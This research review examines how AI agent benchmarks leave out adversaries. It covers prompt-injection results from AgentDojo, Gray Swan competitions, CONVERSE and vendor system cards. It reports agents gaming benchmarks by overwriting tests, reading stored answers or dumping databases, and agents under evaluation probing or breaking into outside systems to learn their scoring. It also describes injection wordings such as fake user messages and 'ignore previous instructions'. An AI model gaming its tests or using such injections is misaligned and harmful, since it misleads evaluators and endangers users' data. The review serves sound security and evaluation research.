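WebArena's checks test for signs of the intended result, although its reward function takes in the whole sequence of actions and states and so could in principle allow stricter scoring. One task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The program checks only that the latest post is in the right forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". The post would still pass if it also included the user's password.

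An agent can pass a few tau-bench tasks by leaking data. Zhu and colleagues found that in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader checks for text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes all of them. At a real airline, this would be a serious data breach.

Besides testing the requested change, SWE-bench runs a median of 51 additional tests per task to check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. But the tests come from the projects themselves, and programmers seldom write tests for back doors that don't yet exist. A patch that fixed the bug and also opened a back door could therefore pass. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that running tests does not guarantee reliable code, but the problems they mention concern quality, such as less efficient or less readable code.

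Zhu and colleagues recommend that state checks cover irrelevant parts of the environment, such as files that the task gives no reason to touch. This partial remedy would catch an agent that deletes an extra folder, but it could still miss one that steals a password, because reading a secret and sending it elsewhere need not change any file on the user's machine. To catch that, designers would have to record what leaves the machine and decide in advance what the agent may send to whom, which would amount to writing a good part of a threat model.

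ST-WebAgentBench attaches policies to 375 web tasks, on matters such as user consent and staying within set boundaries. Its main measure, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking a policy. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that this figure is on average less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate, so more than a third of the apparent successes involved a broken policy. An agent can break a policy without anyone misleading it, so these violations were not necessarily caused by attacks.

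### Security moved into its own benchmarks

Researchers built separate benchmarks for safety and security, while capability benchmarks kept their simple scores. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 of these safety and security benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only two date from 2023, and the number grew most sharply in 2025. The catalogue includes only benchmarks that explicitly measure safety, security or alignment, so it leaves out SWE-bench and other tests that measure only task performance.

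The 40 benchmarks cover several sources of danger besides planted text. In 13, the main source is content in the agent's environment, and in four it is a user who asks for harm. Nine concern interactions between several agents, eight concern incentives or features of the task, and six concern tendencies of the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown.

Separate benchmarks would matter less if each one also measured whether the agent was still useful. Li and colleagues found that most do not:

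| What the benchmark measures | Benchmarks out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Safety alone | 24 |
| Safety and utility, reported separately | 12 |
| A joint score for safety and utility | 3 |
| Refusal of legitimate requests | 1 |

On most of the 24 benchmarks that measure safety alone, the do-nothing agent mentioned earlier would look perfectly safe. A weak agent can also look safe. WASP, a test of web agents, found that some agents tried to follow the attacker's instructions but couldn't finish the job, and called this "security by incompetence". The apparent protection would disappear as the agents improved.

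The 12 benchmarks with separate figures, including AgentDojo, avoid this problem. But two separate averages still don't show whether the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. The counts are probably about right, but Li and colleagues report no agreement rate between independent human coders and note that a few benchmarks are near the boundary between categories.

Keeping security benchmarks separate also affects which tasks researchers test under attack, because a security benchmark normally has its own tasks, tools and environment. A developer can run the same model on SWE-bench and AgentDojo and publish both results without learning how often it would follow a malicious GitHub issue while fixing a bug. Measuring that would require putting the attack into the coding task.

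### Do security benchmarks rank models alike?

If models that did well on one security benchmark also did well on the others, a separate security score might be good enough. It could stand in for resistance to attack in general, including on tasks where nobody had tested it. Li and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement by comparing 12 models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm, in which a user asks for harmful actions;
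- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which outside content contains planted instructions;
- ODCV-Bench, in which pressure to meet a target tempts the agent to break rules.

They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares several rankings of the same items:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks on all the benchmarks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically and 0 if the totals are all equal.

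Li and colleagues obtained W = 0.10 and p = 0.94, using the 11 models with complete results. Random rankings give an average W of one divided by the number of benchmarks, or 0.25 for four, so 0.10 is lower than chance would typically produce. The p-value means that unrelated rankings would give a W at least this high about 94% of the time. They report no evidence of agreement and conclude that the choice of benchmark can change which models look safe.

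This is limited evidence, because the test could easily miss mild agreement among the benchmarks. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 before p falls below 0.05.

One of the four benchmarks, InjecAgent, also barely ranks the models. Ten of the 11 models had an attack success rate of zero, and Grok 4.20 had 2%, or one successful attack in 50. The AgentHarm ranking is also fragile, since two models scored 4% and three scored 6%, a difference of one task in 50. Noise of this kind would hide any agreement between the benchmarks' rankings.

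On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but, surprisingly, only 40% of the time against Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Li and colleagues conclude that capable agents really are vulnerable because they follow every instruction, including planted ones. They point out that the models ranked similarly in most of AgentDojo's settings, but a scoring error that affected every setting would produce the same consistency. They calculated attack success as one minus a security score, so if they were wrong about whether a higher score meant more security, the ranking would be reversed.

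Nothing in the paper proves such a mistake, but the conclusion depends heavily on this column. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19 rather than 0.10, which is still no sign of agreement (p is about 0.67). Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56 and lowers p to about 0.01, which would mean the benchmarks agree to some extent. Someone should check the raw AgentDojo logs before relying on either result.

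Even if the scores are right, these benchmarks could disagree without any of them being faulty, because they mostly test different things. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same kind of attack, and the models score almost the same on InjecAgent, so the study can't show whether two good tests of indirect prompt injection would agree. It does give some reason not to treat a good score on one security benchmark as evidence of security in general.

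### When the agent attacks the test

Designers who assume benign inputs often also assume that the agent will try to do the task rather than just get the score. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for designers. It includes checks for task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and outcome validity, meaning that a positive result indicates success. They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven, and with reporting in all ten.

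The simplest failure was in tau-bench. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible, and the designers counted them as successes if the database stayed unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore scores 38%, although it cannot look up a ticket or apply a rule. A GPT-4o agent that tried to help the customers scored 35%.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but the password did not prevent anyone from overwriting the files inside. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

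Even CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can hack websites through known weaknesses, had this kind of flaw. For one type of attack, its grader gave credit if a particular command appeared in a log, whether or not the command had run. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find and correct the error.

These findings show what an agent could do, not how often agents do it. A program that returns nothing is not trying to cheat, and many published scores on these benchmarks may be honest. But a capable agent under pressure to score well may find the same gaps. In the BAITBENCH results described earlier, leading agents took planted shortcuts in more than half of their runs, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

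Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a benchmark as a computer system under attack, with the agent as a possible attacker. They distinguish inner protections, such as training that discourages an agent from cheating, from outer protections, such as keeping the answers on a separate machine. They think current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. Relying on them is especially risky in security research, where benchmarks measure the ability to find weaknesses. If the target program is well defended and the test machine is not, breaking into the test machine may be the easier way to get the answer.

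On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find information, some agents recognised that they were in a test after processing about 30 million tokens (the units of text that language models handle), and searched the web for the test's specification. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR later concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

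Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest hiding random values, known as canaries, in places that an honest agent has no reason to look. If one turns up in the agent's output, researchers know not to trust the score. They also suggest paying for a deliberate attempt to cheat before anyone uses the benchmark. For example, designers could give an agent $10,000 worth of computing to break the test. If it fails, and honest agents can solve the tasks for less than that, a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that this is no guarantee, and a budget that is adequate for today's agents may be too small for next year's.

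The checklist addresses some of the same problems. It calls for isolating agents from the correct answers, preventing them from passing by listing every possible answer, and making AI judges resistant to manipulation. AGENT4SCI's designers used the checklist to describe their safeguards, such as keeping the agent away from the test data, and named the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. But the checklist has no item about outsiders who plant text in the material an agent reads, so a team can follow it carefully and produce a much more trustworthy capability score without ever considering what would happen if someone tried to mislead the agent.

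## What happens to agents' results when an adversary is added?

An agent under attack usually completes fewer of its user's tasks and sometimes carries out the attacker's task too. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack, which is all an ordinary capability benchmark would have measured. Under attack, it completed 50% of user tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 48% of cases.

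### How AgentDojo works

Those figures come from AgentDojo, which simulates four settings where an assistant uses tools such as email and bank transfers. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and it pairs every task with every goal in the same setting.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
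| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One banking example pairs a user who asks the agent to pay a bill described in a text file with an attacker who wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account.

For each pair, the software inserts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or a web page. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the software can choose a place the agent will read. After the run, one program checks whether the agent did the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

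AgentDojo reports the three measures defined earlier and calculates the two attack measures over the 629 pairs. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Testers can also give the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request to check whether the agent is capable of achieving it.

### The results from 2024

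The main attack was a message that claimed to come from the user, addressed the model by name and asked it to do the attacker's task first. These are the results for seven of the ten models:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
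| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

The table shows how an attack can change a comparison, though all of these models are now obsolete. On clean tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus by almost 12 percentage points. Under attack, the difference between them was within the margin of error, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the attacker's instructions three times as often as Claude 3 Opus.

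The attack's success rate depended heavily on its wording. Against GPT-4o, the word "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal worked in 3.7% of cases, an order to ignore previous instructions worked in 5.4%, and the message that claimed to come from the user worked in 47.7%. (One table in the paper gives 57.7% for that message, but two others give 47.7%, so the higher figure is probably a misprint.) Someone who tried only the first two wordings would have thought GPT-4o was fairly secure.

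The attack text from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, succeeded in only 5.7% of cases. InjecAgent gives the model a single tool result that already contains the planted text, and doesn't test whether the agent can plan or finish the user's task. Recent models' near-perfect results on InjecAgent, described in the previous section, may only mean that the models have learned to ignore a well-known phrase.

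An attack's success also depends on where its text is placed. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo's tasks on 13 models and put the same attack text in either a tool's output or the tool's description. Against Gemini-3-Flash, the attack succeeded 8.8% of the time in the output and 74.6% in the description. Against GPT-4.1, it succeeded 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description. Moving the text reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

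Most models had no large hidden weakness of this kind. Using the worse of the two locations, instead of the tool output alone, raised the median model's attack success rate by 1.4 points. The mean rise was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Testing only one location can therefore give a rate that is far too low for a few models, even if it is about right for many.

Li and colleagues reported a doubtful 100% attack success rate for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. Sakib and colleagues found that the model's rate was 29.4 points higher when they counted the worse location than when they counted tool output alone, so its rate for tool output can't have been above 70.6%. The two studies may have used different attack texts, so the discrepancy doesn't prove an error, but it is another reason to check the raw logs.

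### People who attack for prizes

A person who attacks an agent can see what fails and try something else. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in March and April 2025 that let people attack agents this way, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. The attempts produced more than 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed repeatedly.

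Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent as its user. Only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attempts raised this to nearly 100% for most models.

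Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested only attacks through planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. This is evidently the competition behind the CAISI figures in the first section. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

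Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate against Opus 4.5, attackers still beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But the rates also include every clumsy early attempt, so an attacker who sends only polished attacks should succeed more often. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times the original rate.

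### One attempt and fifteen

Language models can also play the persistent attacker. The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, July 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The attacking model writes a text, sees how the defender responds and revises the text, for up to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round with no memory of the last, as if the attacker had opened a new session.

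In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. Counting only the first round would have missed most of the successful attacks and most of the difference between the models. The rates were still rising at round 15, so more rounds might have raised them further.

Repetition alone could explain some of this increase. A 1% chance repeated 15 times gives about 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵), which is not far below Gemini's 16.8%. But a separate test on three scenarios showed that learning matters too. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none of 36, although they also had 15 tries. One can estimate the effect of repetition from a precise single-attempt rate, but not how quickly an attacker will learn.

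Zou (2025) argued in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Gray Swan results, that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security. This problem is an old one in machine learning, where defences that looked strong often failed once attackers adapted to them.

The absolute rates from Jain and colleagues are less useful than the comparison between one round and 15, because the defenders had no real tools and most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests. The results also depend on the assumption that defenders have no memory. In another test on three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against such defenders and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered earlier rounds.

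### Attacks that look like ordinary business

An attacker can work through negotiation instead of planting a command. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested assistants that negotiate with another company's agent. Twelve invented users wanted help with travel, insurance or buying a home, and their assistants could read their emails, health records and financial documents. The company's agent helped with the task but also pursued a hidden aim. Of the 864 attacks, 611 sought private information and 253 tried to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, for example by cancelling an appointment or buying unwanted extras.

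Each request came with a plausible reason. For example, a property company's agent asks about the user's retirement plans, supposedly to find a home that suits an active lifestyle. In the travel scenarios, the results were:

| Model | Parts of the plan completed | Privacy attacks that worked | Security attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 99.1% | 68.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 88.5% | 55.3% |
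| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2% | 55.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 67.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 27.6% | 19.0% |
| o3-mini | 75.5% | 53.4% | 17.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 65.3% | 32.5% | 2.2% |

The completion figures come from the conversations with privacy attacks. GPT-5 finished nearly all of the plan while giving away private data in almost nine attacks out of ten, so a user who looked only at the plan would have been satisfied. GPT-5 was also the judge, but the rates were mostly similar when Gomaa and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

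The assistant had the most trouble protecting information that the company needed in a less detailed form. An estate agent may need to know that a family wants a guest room, but not who visits and how often. In the insurance and property scenarios, attacks on such details worked against Claude Sonnet 4 more than 90% of the time, compared with 58% to 72% for information unrelated to the task. Blocking whole categories of data would not solve this, because the assistant has to share part of the information to do its job.

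### Results for models released in 2026

Developers report tests of new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives unusually detailed results on prompt injection. One test used 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol (the most capable version of GPT-5.6) and 43.9% against the less capable GPT-5.6 Luna.

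Anthropic also had professional attackers target its models in a web browser. They made ten attempts in each of 129 test environments. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Attempts that worked, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Attempts that worked, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
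| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

The safeguards scan tool outputs for planted instructions and separately block tool calls that look dangerous. They seem to work very well, but the results don't show how many legitimate tasks the safeguards interrupt. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.2%, or higher if attempts in the same environment tend to fail together.

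Results differ widely between settings. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 78.6% chance of having succeeded by the 200th.

The developer ran these tests on its own products, so they call for some caution, although Gray Swan and government institutes helped build the 15-attempt test. The Claude models were also among the hardest to attack in the independent Arena results. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later card, says resistance to indirect prompt injection has improved again.

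### Are more capable agents safer?

Several studies suggest that more capable agents are easier to attack. Across the ten models in the 2024 AgentDojo results, benign utility and attack success have a correlation of about 0.73. For the privacy attacks in CONVERSE's travel scenarios, completion and leakage have a correlation of about 0.72, but with only seven models this could be chance (p is about 0.07).

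*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 300 innocent requests that lead to harm, such as logging in to a site that turns out to be a phishing page. Larger open-weight models tended to cause harm more often, mainly because they were better at finishing tasks. However, Claude 4.5 Opus was safer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and not all of the tasks involve an attacker.

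The pattern makes sense if an attack has two stages:

attack success rate = P(agent accepts the attacker's instruction) × P(agent completes it, having accepted it)

If a weak agent accepts 40% of planted instructions but can complete only 25% of those, its attack success rate is 10%. A stronger agent that accepts them half as often but completes 90% of those it accepts would have a rate of 18%. WASP describes the weaker agent's advantage as "security by incompetence". To help estimate the completion rate, testers can give an agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, as AgentDojo allows.

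Greater capability does not necessarily raise the success rate of attacks on an agent, and security training can lower it. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, but it was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The 2025 competition also showed little consistent connection between capability and attack success. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku.

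The 2026 Claude models show no simple relationship between capability and resistance to attack. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes the Opus and Mythos models as more capable, yet in the browser test attacks worked on 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. On the Gray Swan attacks, Mythos 5 did better, at 2.6% against 5.9% for Sonnet 5 with 15 attempts. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, which would not have led a buyer to expect the browser figure.

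A fair comparison uses the same attacks, in the same setting, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. The browser test of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 meets these conditions, so the fall from 31.5% to 3.7% is good evidence of improvement. Anthropic also tested Claude and GPT-5.6 against the same Gray Swan attacks. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as the public gets them, so any difference in safeguards would have helped the competitors. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because participants in the competition had developed some of the attacks against that model.

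Opus 5's 2.0% is for planted commands, while GPT-5's 88.5% in CONVERSE is for plausible requests from a business partner. A model could resist the commands and still answer the requests, so the difference doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. The rate for a single model also varies with the test. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% across all Arena attempts, 2.5% for attacks that had already worked on some model, and 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack in another Gray Swan benchmark.

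The evidence fits the view that agents lose some accidental protection as they become more capable, but that training and safeguards can protect them deliberately. A developer therefore can't infer from a high or low capability score whether an agent is secure.

### Thirty days of hostile pages

Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks on a clean benchmark. In use, it meets two hostile pages a day, and each attack succeeds 2% of the time. It meets 60 such pages in 30 days, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

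1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70, or about 70%.

The agent's benchmark score is still 80%, because the benchmark contains none of those pages. At a success rate of 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 11%.

Khodayari and colleagues found so few hostile pages in their web crawl that an agent browsing at random would have to read about 250,000 pages a day to encounter two hostile ones. The example therefore fits an agent that someone has chosen to attack, or one that reads an inbox that anyone can send messages to.

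If the attempts aren't independent, the 2% figure alone is consistent with any chance from 2% to 100% that at least one attack succeeds in a month. The chance is 2% if all 60 attacks succeed or fail together, and it could reach 100% if successes were spread so evenly that every month contained at least one.

Real attempts tend to succeed or fail together to some extent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time per attempt. Ten independent attempts at that rate would break 97% of the environments, but the actual figure was 55%.

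Whether this helps a particular user depends on which pages the agent meets. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of hostile page, and the agent falls for one kind 20% of the time and never falls for the others. The average success rate is still 2%. If each user's agent meets only one kind of page all month, a tenth of users are almost certain to be compromised and the rest are safe, so a random user's risk is about 10%. But if every page is chosen at random from all ten kinds, each has a 2% chance of success and the monthly risk goes back to 70%.

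An attacker who learns from earlier attempts increases the risk. If the chance of success is 2% on each of the first 30 pages and 5% on each of the next 30, the chance of at least one compromise rises to about 88%. A developer can limit further damage by blocking an attack once it has worked. But blocking it lowers a user's chance of a first compromise only if the developer learned of the attack from a failed attempt or from somebody else's agent.

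## Do publication and market incentives explain the omission?

Incentives probably explain part of the omission, but almost all of the evidence is correlational. Researchers and companies have incentives to leave adversaries out, and many do, but this doesn't prove that the incentives are the cause.

The omission has four plausible causes. Reviewers may reward other things, attack tests may cost too much, the people who know how to attack agents may work in a separate community, and the losses from an insecure agent may fall on its users rather than its developer. All four could be true at once, but they lead to somewhat different predictions.

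### Rewards for performance and novelty

If reviewers and readers reward better scores and new methods, authors will give their limited space to those. Attacking their own agent usually provides neither, because it makes the agent look worse and uses someone else's method. If this explanation is right, influential papers will justify their work by its performance and novelty and say little about what could go wrong.

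Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 of the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality treated as desirable. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project served a societal need, and 68% mentioned no such need. One paper discussed possible negative consequences, and another only mentioned them.

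These were the most common qualities, with the results of an earlier round of coding from Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022):

| Quality | Published paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96% | 87% |
| Generalisation | 89% | 79% |
| Building on past work | 88% | 79% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% | 72% |
| Efficiency | 84% | 73% |
| Novelty | 77% | 63% |

The same six qualities rank highest both times, but the figures for novelty differ by 14 points, so the exact percentages depend on the coding. In the published version, pairs of coders agreed only moderately about which qualities a paper valued (0.45 on a variant of the kappa measure described earlier), but much more about whether it discussed negative consequences (0.79).

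The papers consistently measured performance as average correctness, with every case counting equally. The averages in agent benchmarks continue this older habit.

The paper's tables give no percentage for security or robustness, but an appendix has some indirect evidence of how often they appear. Birhane and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on their annotated sentences and ran them on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. They trained a classifier only for qualities with at least 20 example sentences. Security was one of these, so it appeared in at least 20 of the more than 3,500 annotated sentences. The chart of results lists robustness about halfway down and security and privacy at the bottom. The order appears to be by frequency, but Birhane and colleagues don't explain it, and they warn that most of these estimates are unreliable.

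The appendix also prints a random selection of annotated sentences. Several of those labelled "security" concern defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. In the main text, a sentence used to illustrate novelty includes the phrase "the first attack algorithm proposed for this threat model". So some of these influential papers did study adversaries, even though only two of the 100 mentioned negative consequences. The 1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many authors considered an attacker. The "robustness" label is not much better, since one sentence with that label is only about a result holding across different architectures and loss functions.

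The sentence about the new attack also suggests a better version of the explanation, in which the reward for novelty moves adversaries into separate papers rather than suppressing research on them. Researchers can publish a paper on a new way to hijack agents. But Birhane and colleagues found that very few papers presented the use of an existing method in a new domain as their main merit, so running a known attack on a new planning agent would add only a table of results to a paper.

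This version fits the growth of agent-security research much better than the simple one does. *A Survey on Agentic Security* covers 274 papers and describes a rapidly growing literature. Some of those papers are about agents that do security work rather than attacks on agents, but there are clearly enough publishable attacks to sustain a field.

The sample used by Birhane and colleagues ends in 2019, before language-model agents existed in anything like their current form. A larger follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), analysed 226,600 abstracts from 86 venues between 2013 and 2022. The researchers read 100 abstracts to identify ten popular values, then used word lists to detect those values in the rest. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability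 and novelty, which agrees with the earlier study. Security is not one of the ten values, and the nearest category combines fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. The study therefore supports the claim about what authors advertise, but it can't show how often they mention attackers.

Papers have become more likely to discuss negative consequences. *Decoding Large-Language Models* (2024), a review of research on language models, found that 43% of articles explicitly acknowledged limitations and ethical considerations, and that newer articles did so more often. Of that 43%, 58% examined the ethical impact of the work, or about a quarter of all the articles. The samples and questions differ too much for a direct comparison with the earlier 1%, but the gap is large. Conferences had also begun to ask about negative impacts. The NeurIPS checklist quoted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist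 Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), for example, includes security among those that authors might discuss.

All of these studies examined published work, so they show what successful authors emphasise, but not how reviewers would have treated the same papers with an attack test added. Comparing reviews and acceptance decisions for otherwise similar agent papers with and without an attack test would provide much better evidence.

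### What an attack test costs the authors

An adversary also makes an experiment larger. The number of runs is roughly

runs = T + P × K × M

where T is the number of ordinary tasks, P is the number of pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, K is the number of attempts on each pair, and M is the number of agents that the authors attack. The original version of AgentDojo, with 97 tasks and 629 pairs, gives an idea of the scale:

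| What the authors run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Their own agent, no attack | 97 |
| The same, plus one fixed attack | 726 |
| The same, plus that attack on four earlier agents | 3,242 |
| Their own agent, with and without attack, up to 15 attempts per pair | up to 9,532 |

The third row matters because papers compare a new agent with older ones. Researchers can often copy the older agents' clean scores from earlier papers. If those papers contain no attack results, the researchers have to attack the older agents themselves, and the total rises to 33 times the original 97 runs.

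A team could run a much cheaper test, such as planting one hidden instruction in each of the 97 tasks, for a total of 194 runs. Computing cost alone is therefore a weak excuse for testing no attacks at all. But the team might learn little about its agent's security if it happened to choose an ineffective wording for the attack.

Labour may be the larger obstacle. To add an attacker to a benchmark such as SWE-bench, researchers would have to decide where an outsider could insert text, choose the attacker's goals and build a program that detects whether the agent carried them out. Writing the attack text may take fairly little work. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, most attacks on agents succeed without access to the model's internals. About two in five are attacks on standalone language models that carry over to agents unchanged or become stronger there, so a team can reuse much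 existing work.

Skilled human attackers cost more. The prizes in Gray Swan's 2025 competition came to about $7,800 per model attacked, which a large company could easily afford but many university groups could not. That figure excludes staff time and computing, and prize money is a poor guide to what an ordinary team would spend. A more useful figure would be the number of hours it takes to add a modest attack test to a typical agent paper.

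Testing an agent against attacks does not by itself lower the score that most readers see, because authors can put the clean score in the abstract and the attack results further down. Defending the agent can lower the clean score, as one of the guard programs described earlier did. *A Survey on Agentic Security* found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, which also makes an agent look worse on efficiency, another quality that influential papers emphasise. On a leaderboard that records only clean scores, a team that makes its agent safer may therefore fall behind a rival that doesn't.

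Attack results are also hard to compare. The survey notes a lack of universally comparable measures beyond the attack success rate, and even that rate depends on how the attack is designed. The first team to report such a rate gets little benefit, because readers have nothing to compare it with. The rate becomes more useful once other teams report the same measure.

If effort influences what researchers test, they should attack the parts of an agent that are easiest to test. Consistent with this, the survey found many benchmarks for attacks through the user's request or a tool's response, which are both simple to set up. It found few for attacks through messages between agents or through the step in which an agent reviews its own work. However, real attackers may also be most likely to use the user's request or a tool's response, in which case researchers would have chosen these routes even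 if all attacks were equally easy to test.

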